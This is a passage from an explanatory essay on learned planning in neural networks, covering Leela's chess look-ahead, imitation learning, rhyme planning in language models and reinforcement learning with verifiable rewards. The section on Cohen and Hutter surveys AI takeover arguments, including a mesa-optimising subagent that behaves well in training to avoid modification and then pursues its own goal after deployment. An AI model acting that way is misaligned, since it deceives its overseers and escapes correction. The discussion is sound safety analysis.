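In the parcel example, the targets were 0.84 for D and 0.16 for B. A network that gives D a probability of 0.2 has a cross-entropy of 1.39, which training can reduce to 0.44. The search favored D because it had found the parcel at E, but the targets contain only the two proportions, so the network can represent E only by inferring it.

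The version of Leela in the studies below learned from searches guided by an earlier network, rather than from its own searches, according to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024). Its move probabilities therefore come from imitation, like those of the robot that copied a courier, except that Leela copied a search program.

### Strong chess in a single pass

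In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a network to predict the scores that Stockfish, a chess program that searches heavily, gave to the moves available in positions from 10 million human games. When it plays, the network scores each legal move and picks the one with the highest score, without working out what might follow. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only about 2,300 against other programs.

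The network also had two weaknesses. Its input was only the current position, so it could not tell when a move would repeat an earlier position and allow a draw. And when it was winning easily, it gave many moves almost the same high score and could alternate between them without finishing the game. The researchers had to use Stockfish to choose among the top moves in such positions.

The shuffling may come from the scores and not from a lack of look-ahead, even though it looks like play without a plan. A program that searched would have the same trouble if it scored all winning positions alike, and Leela's search can include a small bonus for shorter wins.

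Leela's network is also strong without its search. According to Jenner and colleagues, the version they studied solves puzzles about as well as the network that Ruoss and colleagues trained, and newer versions of Leela do better. Jenner and colleagues suggest that both networks might look ahead internally. Strong play doesn't show whether they do, because a large enough collection of good shortcuts might also produce it.

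### Future moves inside Leela's network

Leela's network is a transformer, like most language models. It stores a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates them in 15 layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information between squares. The network always stops after 15 layers, whereas the Sokoban network can run for extra ticks on a hard level.

Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead in positions where it should matter most. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning line, and discarded those that a much smaller network could solve or that Leela's network got wrong. They then kept only the puzzles where the opponent's reply was fairly obvious, which left about 22,500.

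Each player's turn counts as one move here, so the first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's follow-up. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black captures it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network that looks ahead should be using information about h4 when it chooses the knight move.

To test this, they made a small change to each position, such as adding a pawn, that ruined the winning move without much affecting the smaller network's choice. They ran Leela's network on both positions, then ran it on the original again, replacing the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the changed position. If the network then gave the winning move a lower probability, it had been using the information stored on that square.

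Replacing the numbers in layer 10 for the square where the third move lands reduced the probability of the correct first move, on average, by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. Replacing those for the most influential unrelated square had the effect of a drop from 50% to about 37%.

One attention head often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, blocking that single connection had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. Blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together usually had a much smaller effect.

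Other heads follow the movements of particular pieces. For example, a "rook head" connects squares that a rook could move between. Jenner and colleagues stopped these heads from carrying information out of the third move's square when that move used the matching piece. In 60% of the puzzles with longer winning lines, this also had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. So the network seems to use these heads to work out what the piece will do once it reaches that square.

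Finally, they trained a simple probe to predict the square of the third move from the network's activations and the square of the first move. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

Together, these results are good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose its current move. They are weaker evidence of search, because Jenner and colleagues followed only one line in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares that line with others. They also chose puzzles that the network solves and that simple rules probably don't, so the results do not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games.

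### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh move is the player's fourth, after three replies by the opponent. Probes found its square more often than probes on a random network did, but their accuracy was low. The network seems to carry reliable information about the third move but only traces of information about the seventh.

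The head that carries information back from the third move also carries it back from the fifth. It responds most strongly when the opponent captures the piece the player has just moved and the player's next move is to a different square. This pattern of moves seems to have a similar effect at the start of the line and two moves later, so the network may be reusing one mechanism at different distances.

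But the mechanism is rather specialised. If the first three moves go to three different squares, no single head has a strong effect. One head is more important when the line ends in checkmate, and another when it does not. The network seems to have separate methods for different kinds of tactics, whereas a tree search would treat all these lines the same way.

Cruz also tested whether the network compares lines, using 609 positions with two good first moves, A and B, to which the network gave roughly equal probability. Each move had its own follow-up. Disrupting the information on the square of B's follow-up often made the network more likely to play A, and vice versa. We would expect this if the network evaluates each move partly by what it makes possible two turns later. The effects were small, and the network had only two lines to compare, but the test addresses the main gap in the earlier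 study.

Disrupting the squares of the opponent's replies had little direct effect, although probes could find some information about those replies. Ignoring them would be a serious omission in a chess planner, but many of the replies in these puzzles are nearly forced, so the network may not need to weigh them. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot establish whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

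### Correct moves that the network discards

Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles the network fails. Sandmann and colleagues studied those failures by reading off the move the network would choose at each layer. To do this, they switched off the later layers' contributions and passed the rest to the network's output stage. Play improves greatly towards the last layer. In a tournament between the layers, the moves chosen after layer 10 earned a rating of 1,082, those chosen just before the last layer 1,670, and those of the full network 2,268.

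In some puzzles, however, an earlier layer has the right answer but the final output is wrong. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". The full network solves 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. Their figures imply that about 450 of its failures, or roughly two-fifths, are forgotten puzzles.

In one example, the player can force checkmate in two turns by capturing with the queen, and every other move loses. The network's probability for the capture falls from 88% two layers before the end to 31% in the next layer and 6% in the final output, where the most probable move is retreating the queen to c8.

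In the general set, 57% of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues also collected a larger set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles, using criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues. In this larger set, more than three-quarters of the correct first moves are checks, and a similar share are captures. The network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of these puzzles.

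Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these positions and found that the network was still using its look-ahead, but something else had more influence on the output. The third move's square again had an unusually large effect. A probe found the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. In the example with the queen, blocking the connection that carries information back from the third move lowered the winning move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

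An earlier layer can rank the correct move first without looking ahead. In the same example, the winning capture was the top choice after the first layer, with a probability of 46%. But that layer gave 98% of its probability to four queen captures, three of which lose badly, so it seems to have been right only because it favours captures.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore tested how often the correct answer depended on look-ahead. They used puzzles where they had found look-ahead and where the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. Blocking the look-ahead connections in two heads displaced the move from first place in 44.4% of cases, compared with 7.5% when they blocked the strongest other connection in each head. The 44.4% is a minimum because the information can also travel by other routes, but look-ahead may have been unnecessary in many of the remaining cases.

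### A learned preference for safe play

Sandmann and colleagues used measures of king safety and threats from an old version of Stockfish to find out what overrides the solution. Earlier layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king, while later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and stopping the opponent's threats.

They then used ordinary games to calculate how to change the network's internal numbers so that it would give less priority to stopping threats. Making this change just before the last layer raised the share of puzzles solved in the general set from 88.6% to 92.4%. The changed network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. The change also recovered 71.7% of the larger set of forgotten puzzles.

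Changes in random directions helped much less, so a preference for safety probably contributes to the failures. But with the targeted change, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so the change must do more than recover solutions the network had already found. This may be because aggressive moves generally work well in puzzles.

When Sandmann and colleagues made a similar change in an early layer, about three-quarters of the improvement on the forgotten puzzles that the change recovered still arose in the last layer. This supports the idea of an override more directly, but they have not identified the exact mechanism. They also found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but tested the causes in only one.

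The network plays much better with its late layers than without them, so they are not simply a fault. Safe moves are usually better than speculative sacrifices, but puzzles are made up of exceptions to this rule.

### What the search would have taught

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the network failed on the forgotten puzzles because the search it was trained to copy ranked the wrong move first. They ran that search from each puzzle with its original settings. On average, it put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, and it ranked that move first in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. They probably never did, and the network's tendency to play safe moves carried over from positions where those moves were right.

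Sandmann and colleagues also tested the full engine, which combines the network with search. They compared it with a version whose search took its prior from the network's second-to-last layer. The table gives the share of puzzles in which each engine played the correct first move, by the number of positions it was allowed to search.

| Puzzles | Source of the prior | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
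|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Last layer | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Forgotten | Layer before last | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Solved | Last layer | 100% | 99.98% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Solved | Layer before last | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.97% | 99.99% |

When the engine searches only one position, it plays the network's first choice, so the usual engine's scores of 0% and 100% follow from how the researchers sorted the puzzles. On forgotten puzzles, the last layer gives the solution a low prior, so the search takes longer to overcome it. The same thing happened to the delivery robot when its prior favoured B.

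Explicit search succeeds because it applies the network to the position after the sacrifice, where the network can detect the win. At the start of a forgotten puzzle, the value head gives the player a 21.6% chance of winning on average, compared with 75.6% after the correct move.

### Containing look-ahead and being governed by it

Bush and colleagues require a planner's plans to influence what it does. Leela's network can meet that condition even when it plays the wrong move. In the example with the queen, look-ahead raised the winning move's probability, but not enough for the network to play it. So besides showing that a plan affects the output, we need to know how often it decides the action and what happens when it conflicts with a learned preference.

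An engineer who had found only the look-ahead in Leela's network and used it to predict the next move would often be wrong in forgotten puzzles. An engineer who watched only the moves might conclude, often mistakenly, that the network could not detect a checkmate two turns away.

A network can also play the planner's move without looking ahead. The first layer favoured the winning queen capture without looking ahead, but it also favoured three losing ones. A table of moves copied from a planner gives the planner's move in every position it covers. Such a system matches the planner until it meets a position where its shortcuts lead to a different move, as the Q-learning robot did when the tunnel opened.

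This makes it hard to assign a single goal to Leela's network. In 97% of the larger set of forgotten puzzles, its value head rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network plays. The network therefore does not reliably choose the move whose outcome it rates best, even when it favoured that move a few layers earlier. The full engine comes much closer to choosing that move reliably, because its search explicitly compares the outcomes until they outweigh the network's initial preference.

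## Goal-directed behaviour learned by imitating people

A language model learns to write from people, much as Leela's network learned to play chess from a program that searches. People wrote much of the model's training text while trying to achieve something, such as fixing a fault or winning an argument. A model that predicts such writing well will often predict steps towards the writer's goal, and a computer can carry those steps out.

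### Predictions used as actions

In pretraining, a language model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average of

−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token that actually came next. The formula takes no account of whether the writer succeeded at anything.

Suppose the training text includes thousands of logs of engineers repairing websites, with each command followed by the computer's reply. Given a new log that begins with a broken website, the model predicts that the engineer will check whether the disk is full. A small program runs that command and adds the reply to the log, and the model predicts the next command. If the disk is full, engineers usually delete old files, so the model outputs a command to delete some. If the computer refuses permission, the model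 outputs a command that engineers tend to use after a refusal. The steps vary with the computer's replies, but they end with the website working again. This is goal-directed behaviour, even though training never scored the model on whether it repaired a website.

The model also copies how often people make each choice. If 70% of engineers check the disk first and 30% restart the server first, the best predicted probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. A system that samples from these probabilities will restart the server first 30% of the time, even if checking the disk works far better.

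### Errors outside the demonstrations

The logs cover only situations that engineers get into. If the model deletes a folder that no engineer would have deleted, it has to make its next prediction in a situation unlike any in training. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes the system further from anything the engineers demonstrated.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) show in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the total loss from such errors can grow with the square of the task's length. In the worst case, a system never recovers from its first error. If it has a 1% chance of making that error at each step, it spends an average of 37 steps off course in a 100-step task and 114 in a 200-step task. If it always recovered after one step, the averages would be 1 and 2.

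One way to teach a learner to recover from its own mistakes is to let it act, ask the demonstrator what they would have done in the situations it reached, and train it on the answers. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell developed this method, called DAgger, in 2011. Language models get some of the same benefit from ordinary text, because people write about their mistakes and how they corrected them, although a model's mistakes may differ from people's.

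### Asking for a high return

Imitation can also favour the more successful demonstrations. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) used recordings of both good and bad play. Before each action, they inserted the return, which is the total reward the episode went on to collect from that point. The network learned to predict the action from this number and the recent states and actions. A user then enters a high return, and the network outputs the actions that would go with it. As each reward arrives, the program subtracts it from the requested return.

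In the parcel example, a network trained on trips to both parcels would output D when given a target return of 8, and B when given a target return of 2. Changing the target return would change which parcel the robot fetched, without retraining.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action a in state s, given a return R, is proportional to

P(a | s) · P(R | s, a)

The first factor is ordinary imitation. The second is the probability that the action leads to the requested return, which is the kind of prediction a planner makes. Suppose that in the logs, checking the disk first led to a repair within ten minutes 80% of the time, and restarting first did so 20% of the time. Asking for a quick repair raises the probability of checking first from 0.7 to 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or about 0.9. A planner with the same information would check first every time. The network can also learn the 0.9 directly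 from the logs, without evaluating either action's outcome when it acts, so it need not meet the three conditions for planning.

A network trained to imitate the actions that led to a given return can choose badly when returns depend partly on luck, as Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) point out in *You Can't Count on Luck*. Suppose one route always returns 5, and another returns 10 one time in ten and otherwise 0. Every recorded return of 10 came from the second route, so a network given a target of 10 takes that route every time and averages 1. A planner that compares the routes' average returns takes the first route and gets 5.

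### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

A language model might also imitate people's foresight. Poets often choose a rhyme before they write the line that leads to it. A model that outputs one token at a time could do the same, or it could start the line and look for a rhyme only at the end. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

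The researchers trained a more readable substitute for part of the network, with 30 million features, which are internal signals that often respond to a single recognisable concept. They traced which features contributed to the word "rabbit" and found that some were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

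They then changed these features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model tended to end with "habit" and also changed the words leading up to it, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". Making the same kind of change at any other token had no effect on the final word.

Researchers also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. After a line about moonlight, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." After a line about a bot whose responses were never flawed, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", which is grammatical but makes little sense. In that poem, the model wrote a line leading to the inserted word without rejecting the word as a poor choice.

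This is good evidence that a planned word influences the whole line, but weaker evidence that the model evaluates its plans. The model had two candidate endings, but Lindsey and colleagues do not show that it predicted how each line would turn out and compared the results. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may have improvised, or the substitute network may have missed the plan.

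### How far ahead other models plan

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets out two requirements for planning inside a language model. A representation of a future word must cause the model both to output that word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

As with the agent in ForageWorld, a probe's ability to predict what comes later does not by itself show that the model is planning. In one test, a probe could often predict which animal a model was about to introduce into a story. But when the researchers replaced the model's internal numbers at the end of the prompt with those from a different story, the other story's animal appeared less than 10% of the time.

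Their simplest planning task was to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because the word after it is "accountant". They tested five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The two smallest always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Suppressing its features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them fivefold helped in cases where the model had failed.

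These models planned much less in couplets. They usually showed little sign of a plan when they began the second line, and retrieved the rhyming sound from the first line only as they neared the end. Hanna and Ameisen could switch the larger models to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before the new rhyme did not make it easier to reach. The main exceptions were short phrases such as "in the night", where the largest model sometimes had a feature for "night" active before the phrase began.

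Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found planning more widely, in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how a model's internal numbers at the end of a line differ, on average, between two rhyming sounds, then added a multiple of that difference to switch the rhyme. After a line ending in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

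To test for backward planning, researchers took the second lines of rhyming couplets that the models had written, removed the last word, and asked the models for a new one without showing them the first line. The models still chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line must have been leading towards that rhyme.

Differences between the tests may explain part of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so the model could get the rhyme from that line even if the second line's words contributed a little. Maar and colleagues removed that source, which makes a small contribution from those words easier to detect. Both studies found that planning increases with model size.

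In a third study, *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested where in the text a model stores the rhyme it will use. They ran models on pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They then replaced the model's internal numbers at one position with those from the other prompt and counted how often the second line switched to the other rhyme.

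| Model | Switched after a change at the last word | Switched after a change at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B clearly used rhyme information stored at the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carry most of that information to the line break from the last word before it. The largest models in the other two families also had readable rhyme information at the line break, but changing it had almost no effect on the rhyme. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts. Maar and colleagues found that the line break also matters in the much smaller Gemma 2 9B, so size alone does not explain the difference.

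A model that looks back at "fright" whenever it produces a rhyme has less need to store a plan. Changing the model's activations at that word may work much like editing the word itself, so getting a different rhyme this way is weak evidence of planning. The rhyme also affects the words before it, which is stronger evidence.

The same model can also plan in some tasks and improvise in others. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B did both in programming tasks, with no clear rule for when it planned. It improvised on a poem for which Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned, and in some programming tasks it planned towards a wrong answer.

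### What pretraining alone produces

The rhyme experiment cannot show that imitation alone leads to planning, because Anthropic had also trained Claude 3.5 Haiku with reinforcement learning. Hanna and Ameisen's main results have a similar limitation. They come from smaller Qwen-3 models, which the developers trained after pretraining partly to copy larger Qwen-3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning.

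Base models, which have had only pretraining, are a better test. Maar and colleagues tested the base version of every model but one and found signs of planning in all of them, though generally weaker than in the versions trained to follow instructions. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* found planning in both versions of Gemma-2-2B and concludes that the later training refines planning without creating it. So learning to predict text seems to be enough for some short-range planning. But base models may not learn only from people, since developers sometimes add text written by other language models to the pretraining data.

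Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why pretraining might produce so little planning. During pretraining, the model always continues from the writer's words rather than its own. If it fails to plan for "accountant" and expects "a", its loss is slightly higher on that token. But the training text then supplies "an", and the model can predict "accountant" without having prepared for it. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own output, including its bad choices, so it may face more pressure to plan.

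### Characters and the network that produces them

The same base model can continue a doctor's notes or a swindler's letter, though the two writers have different goals. In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus therefore argues that we should distinguish the network from the characters it produces. Janus calls the network a simulator, somewhat like the laws of physics, which govern the movements of both doctor and swindler whatever their aims. On this view, a character can plan and pursue goals while the network only predicts what comes next.

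In *Role play with large language models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a guessing game in which a model is supposed to have thought of an object. When the player gives up, the model names an object that fits its earlier answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. A person would have had one object in mind, but the model had several possible characters available and sampled from them with each reply.

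The simulator view fits base models best. Later training makes one character, the helpful assistant, far more common than the others, and treating that character as separate from the network becomes less useful.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes the idea that such networks only need to match the people they imitate, pointing out that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose someone multiplies the primes 89 and 97 and writes "8633 = 89 × 97". The writer only had to multiply, but a model that has read as far as the equals sign has to factorise 8633 to predict what comes next. Similarly, a scientist writing a paper copies the results from the laboratory's records, while a model has to predict them from the description of the experiment.

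An imitator could write a convincing line of the same kind by choosing its own primes, but the training score depends on predicting this particular line. Pretraining therefore rewards abilities that the writers didn't need, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will acquire them. No network will learn to factorise very large numbers just because they appear in its training text. The objection shows that a predictor can have abilities beyond those of the characters it produces, but not that the network has goals. It is therefore more important to know whether anything else in the network could use those abilities.

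### Whether an imitator could contain an agent

Some writers on AI safety worry that a good imitator could contain a subagent, a part of the network that pursues its own goal. Cohen and Hutter reject this worry in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore imitate people very poorly, so anyone who expects an advanced imitator to do this needs an unusually careful argument. They examine six such arguments and think each fails.

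Yudkowsky argued early on that predicting well requires choosing what to think about. Some subagent in the network must make those choices in order to predict accurately, and more computers would help it do so. Cohen and Hutter reply that this subagent's choices have only ever affected the computation it is part of, so it has no reason to develop a more complicated model in which they also affect the outside world. They add that accurate prediction is a very short-term goal, with little need for more computers.

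He later argued that a system able to imitate people's planning must contain something that plans, and that this planner would find that taking control serves its ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning procedure takes a goal and a list of actions with their effects, and outputs a plan. The procedure can work out which emails would get a factory built without sending them.

This reply is weaker when people connect the imitator to tools, as in the website example, where a program carries out whatever the model outputs. Even then, the plan that reaches the tools is supposed to be the one an engineer would follow, so the planner could take control only by replacing that plan with its own.

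David Krueger suggests that a network trained to imitate people might instead learn to "achieve this in the best possible way", since that may be a simpler rule than "achieve this as a person would". Cohen and Hutter reply that even very careful human work looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure of success, so the data would easily rule out Krueger's rule. Gwern Branwen imagines a model that treats its own text as a story about a superintelligent AI and continues it. Cohen and Hutter answer that the human author being imitated doesn't know how to take over the world, so the character's plan wouldn't work outside the story.

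Paul Christiano argues more abstractly that a predictor might give significant weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings are broadcasting the data it receives and will later slip in a harmful "mistake". But Cohen and Hutter think a hypothesis that generates the same data without the beings would always be simpler.

The last argument adapts the work of Hubinger and colleagues on mesa-optimisers. A subagent might imitate people during training to avoid being changed, then pursue its own goal after deployment. Cohen and Hutter reply that nothing in the subagent's experience would lead it to expect to exist after the next training update. They add that a network that imitates well must contain a part that predicts what a person would do. During training, the subagent would only be approving that part's output, which is a trivial task, so training would tend to replace the subagent with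 something more useful. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive.

The weakest point in the case that imitation is safe is the assumption that an advanced imitator will imitate well wherever it matters. Pretraining scores a network on average accuracy, so one that behaved unlike a person once in a billion tokens would score almost as well. Ross and Bagnell showed that errors can also compound. But an ordinary error would leave the system confused, whereas taking control requires a long series of competent actions towards one goal. Compounding errors would not give the system such a goal, so the worry that it would take control still depends on explaining how a subagent would arise and survive training.

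Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is also narrow. People lie and steal, so a faithful imitator might too. Their argument covers systems that only imitate, but developers also train most widely used language models with rewards.

### Planning learned from other people

People may acquire much of their own agency by imitation. A teenager who applies to university may mostly be doing what family and friends treat as the next step, even if it looks like career planning. The results of that decision arrive years later and are hard to separate from the effects of everything else, so it would be hard to learn from them directly. Copying someone who seems successful is much easier. Over generations, cultures tend to keep the routines that work, so people inherit behaviour that serves long-term goals without having worked out why it does, roughly as spiders inherit web-spinning through natural selection.

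Human long-term planning may be a collection of separate learned habits rather than one general procedure. If so, the human case gives us less reason to expect that training will produce a general planner inside a network. A network could learn the habits one at a time from text, much as language models seem to plan for some words and not others.

The evidence for this view is mostly introspective, and imitation can't be the whole explanation. Someone with a pack of cards and the rules of patience will get better with nobody to copy, probably because each game gives quick feedback. People also combine steps they learned from others into new plans. Someone who needs a visa by June may learn from others how long visas take, but still has to work backwards from June through their own commitments. A chess player may learn from a teacher to look ahead, and then learn through play which kinds of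 looking ahead are worth the effort.

Even if people learn most of their planning from one another, strong planning can be dangerous however a system acquired it. A system that has learned from people how to plan effectively for new problems could do as much harm as one whose designers built in a search for plans.

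## What reinforcement learning adds to language models

Most widely used language models first learn to predict text and then learn from reward. Early reward training relied on people's judgements of the model's answers. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answers instead, which makes it practical to reward a model millions of times for correct ones. Such training could turn a system that imitates people into one that works towards results.

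### Training on answers a program can check

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The language model is the policy, and each action is the choice of a token. When the model finishes an answer, a program called a verifier gives it a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The verifier checks mathematics by comparing the final result with the known one, and code by running it on a set of tests.

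The standard algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and training strengthens those that scored above the group's average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the advantage of answer i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. (In practice, the formula adds a tiny number to σ to avoid dividing by zero.)

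Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then applies the policy-gradient rule, with each answer's advantage in place of the return minus a baseline.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
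|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to strengthen | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to weaken |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success, but the model learns nothing from a group of attempts with no successes. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, about 92% of its groups of eight attempts will contain no correct answer. Cai and colleagues point out that a model therefore learns least from problems just beyond its ability.

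The advantage applies to the whole answer, so training also strengthens any unnecessary steps in a correct answer, just as it did with the delivery robot's flashing lights.

### Written reasoning as a search

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and this text can work as a search. Suppose the problem is to count the pairs of whole numbers from −100 to 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factorises into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y), and each factor gives a family of solutions, one with 51 pairs and the other with 67. A model that adds these gets 118, but if it then writes "Wait, do the families overlap?", it finds that both contain x = 0, y = 0 and corrects its answer to 117.

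The model has proposed an answer, checked it and gone back. It could also have tried another method if factorising had failed. The text records what the model has tried, rather like AlphaZero's search tree. But in AlphaZero a program written by people decides which branch to try next and when to stop, whereas a language model makes these decisions itself by choosing which words to write.

DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, made this kind of training famous. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) explains that its verifier gave one reward for a correct final answer and another for following the required answer format. Nothing scored the reasoning itself, so the model could reason in any way that led to correct answers. It learned to check its own work and reconsider earlier steps.

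*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that these behaviours arose spontaneously, without anyone programming them, but they may have existed before reinforcement learning. People often write "wait" and correct themselves, and pretraining on their text teaches a model to do the same occasionally. Reward may then make the behaviour frequent.

### How much the base model could already do

Researchers often give the base model many attempts at each problem and measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

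Suppose there are two problems, and the base model has a 10% chance of solving each. After reward training, the model solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 10% to 45%. But given 100 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will still solve only one. Training has made the model more reliable but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

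Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. For programming and images, the comparison was with models already trained to follow instructions. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its reward-trained version when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

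A model with hundreds of attempts might guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems that the models could solve. The base model produced at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the reward-trained model did so for 23 of 25. Guessing is less of a problem in programming, because code is unlikely to pass every test by luck.

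They also report that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems. They did not test whether much longer training would take a model beyond its base model's abilities.

In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du tried to get similar improvements from base models without any training. Their method favours answers that are already likely under the base model by raising the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power and rescaling. Suppose one opening word leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and another leads to two answers with probability 0.3 each. Applying the same operation to the first word alone gives the first opening a probability of only about 0.16, because the second starts with a total of 0.6. Applying it to whole answers gives the first opening about 0.61, because it leads to the most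 likely answer.

Listing every possible answer would take far too long, so the method repeatedly rewrites its draft from a random point and usually keeps the new version if the base model assigns it a higher probability. The method searches over answers, but it scores them by likelihood and never checks whether they are correct. The table shows the results for one model with 7 billion parameters.

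| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Sharpening each token | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Sharpening whole answers | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| Reward training on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% |

In mathematics, sharpening the probability distribution for each token produced two-thirds of the gain that reward training did. The full sampling method produced most of the rest, but generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Its lead over the reward-trained model in programming is weaker evidence, because that model was trained only on mathematics. For another model, reward training raised the mathematics score only from 40.0% to 40.6%, so the sampler needed only a small gain to match it.

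Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used each trained model's activations to identify between 5 and 15 kinds of reasoning step. For each kind, they then found a change to the base model's activations that would make it take that kind of step. In the resulting hybrid, the base model writes the text. Where the two models disagree about the next token, the trained model's activations determine which kind of step to trigger.

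Across four reward-trained models, the hybrids recovered an average of about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and trained models while changing only around 5% to 12% of tokens. For the largest model, the hybrid raised accuracy on school-level problems from the base model's 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the trained model's 97.2%. On the harder MATH500 problems, it raised accuracy from 61.1% to 81.8%, well below the trained model's 95.8%. Triggering random kinds of step recovered much less of the gap.

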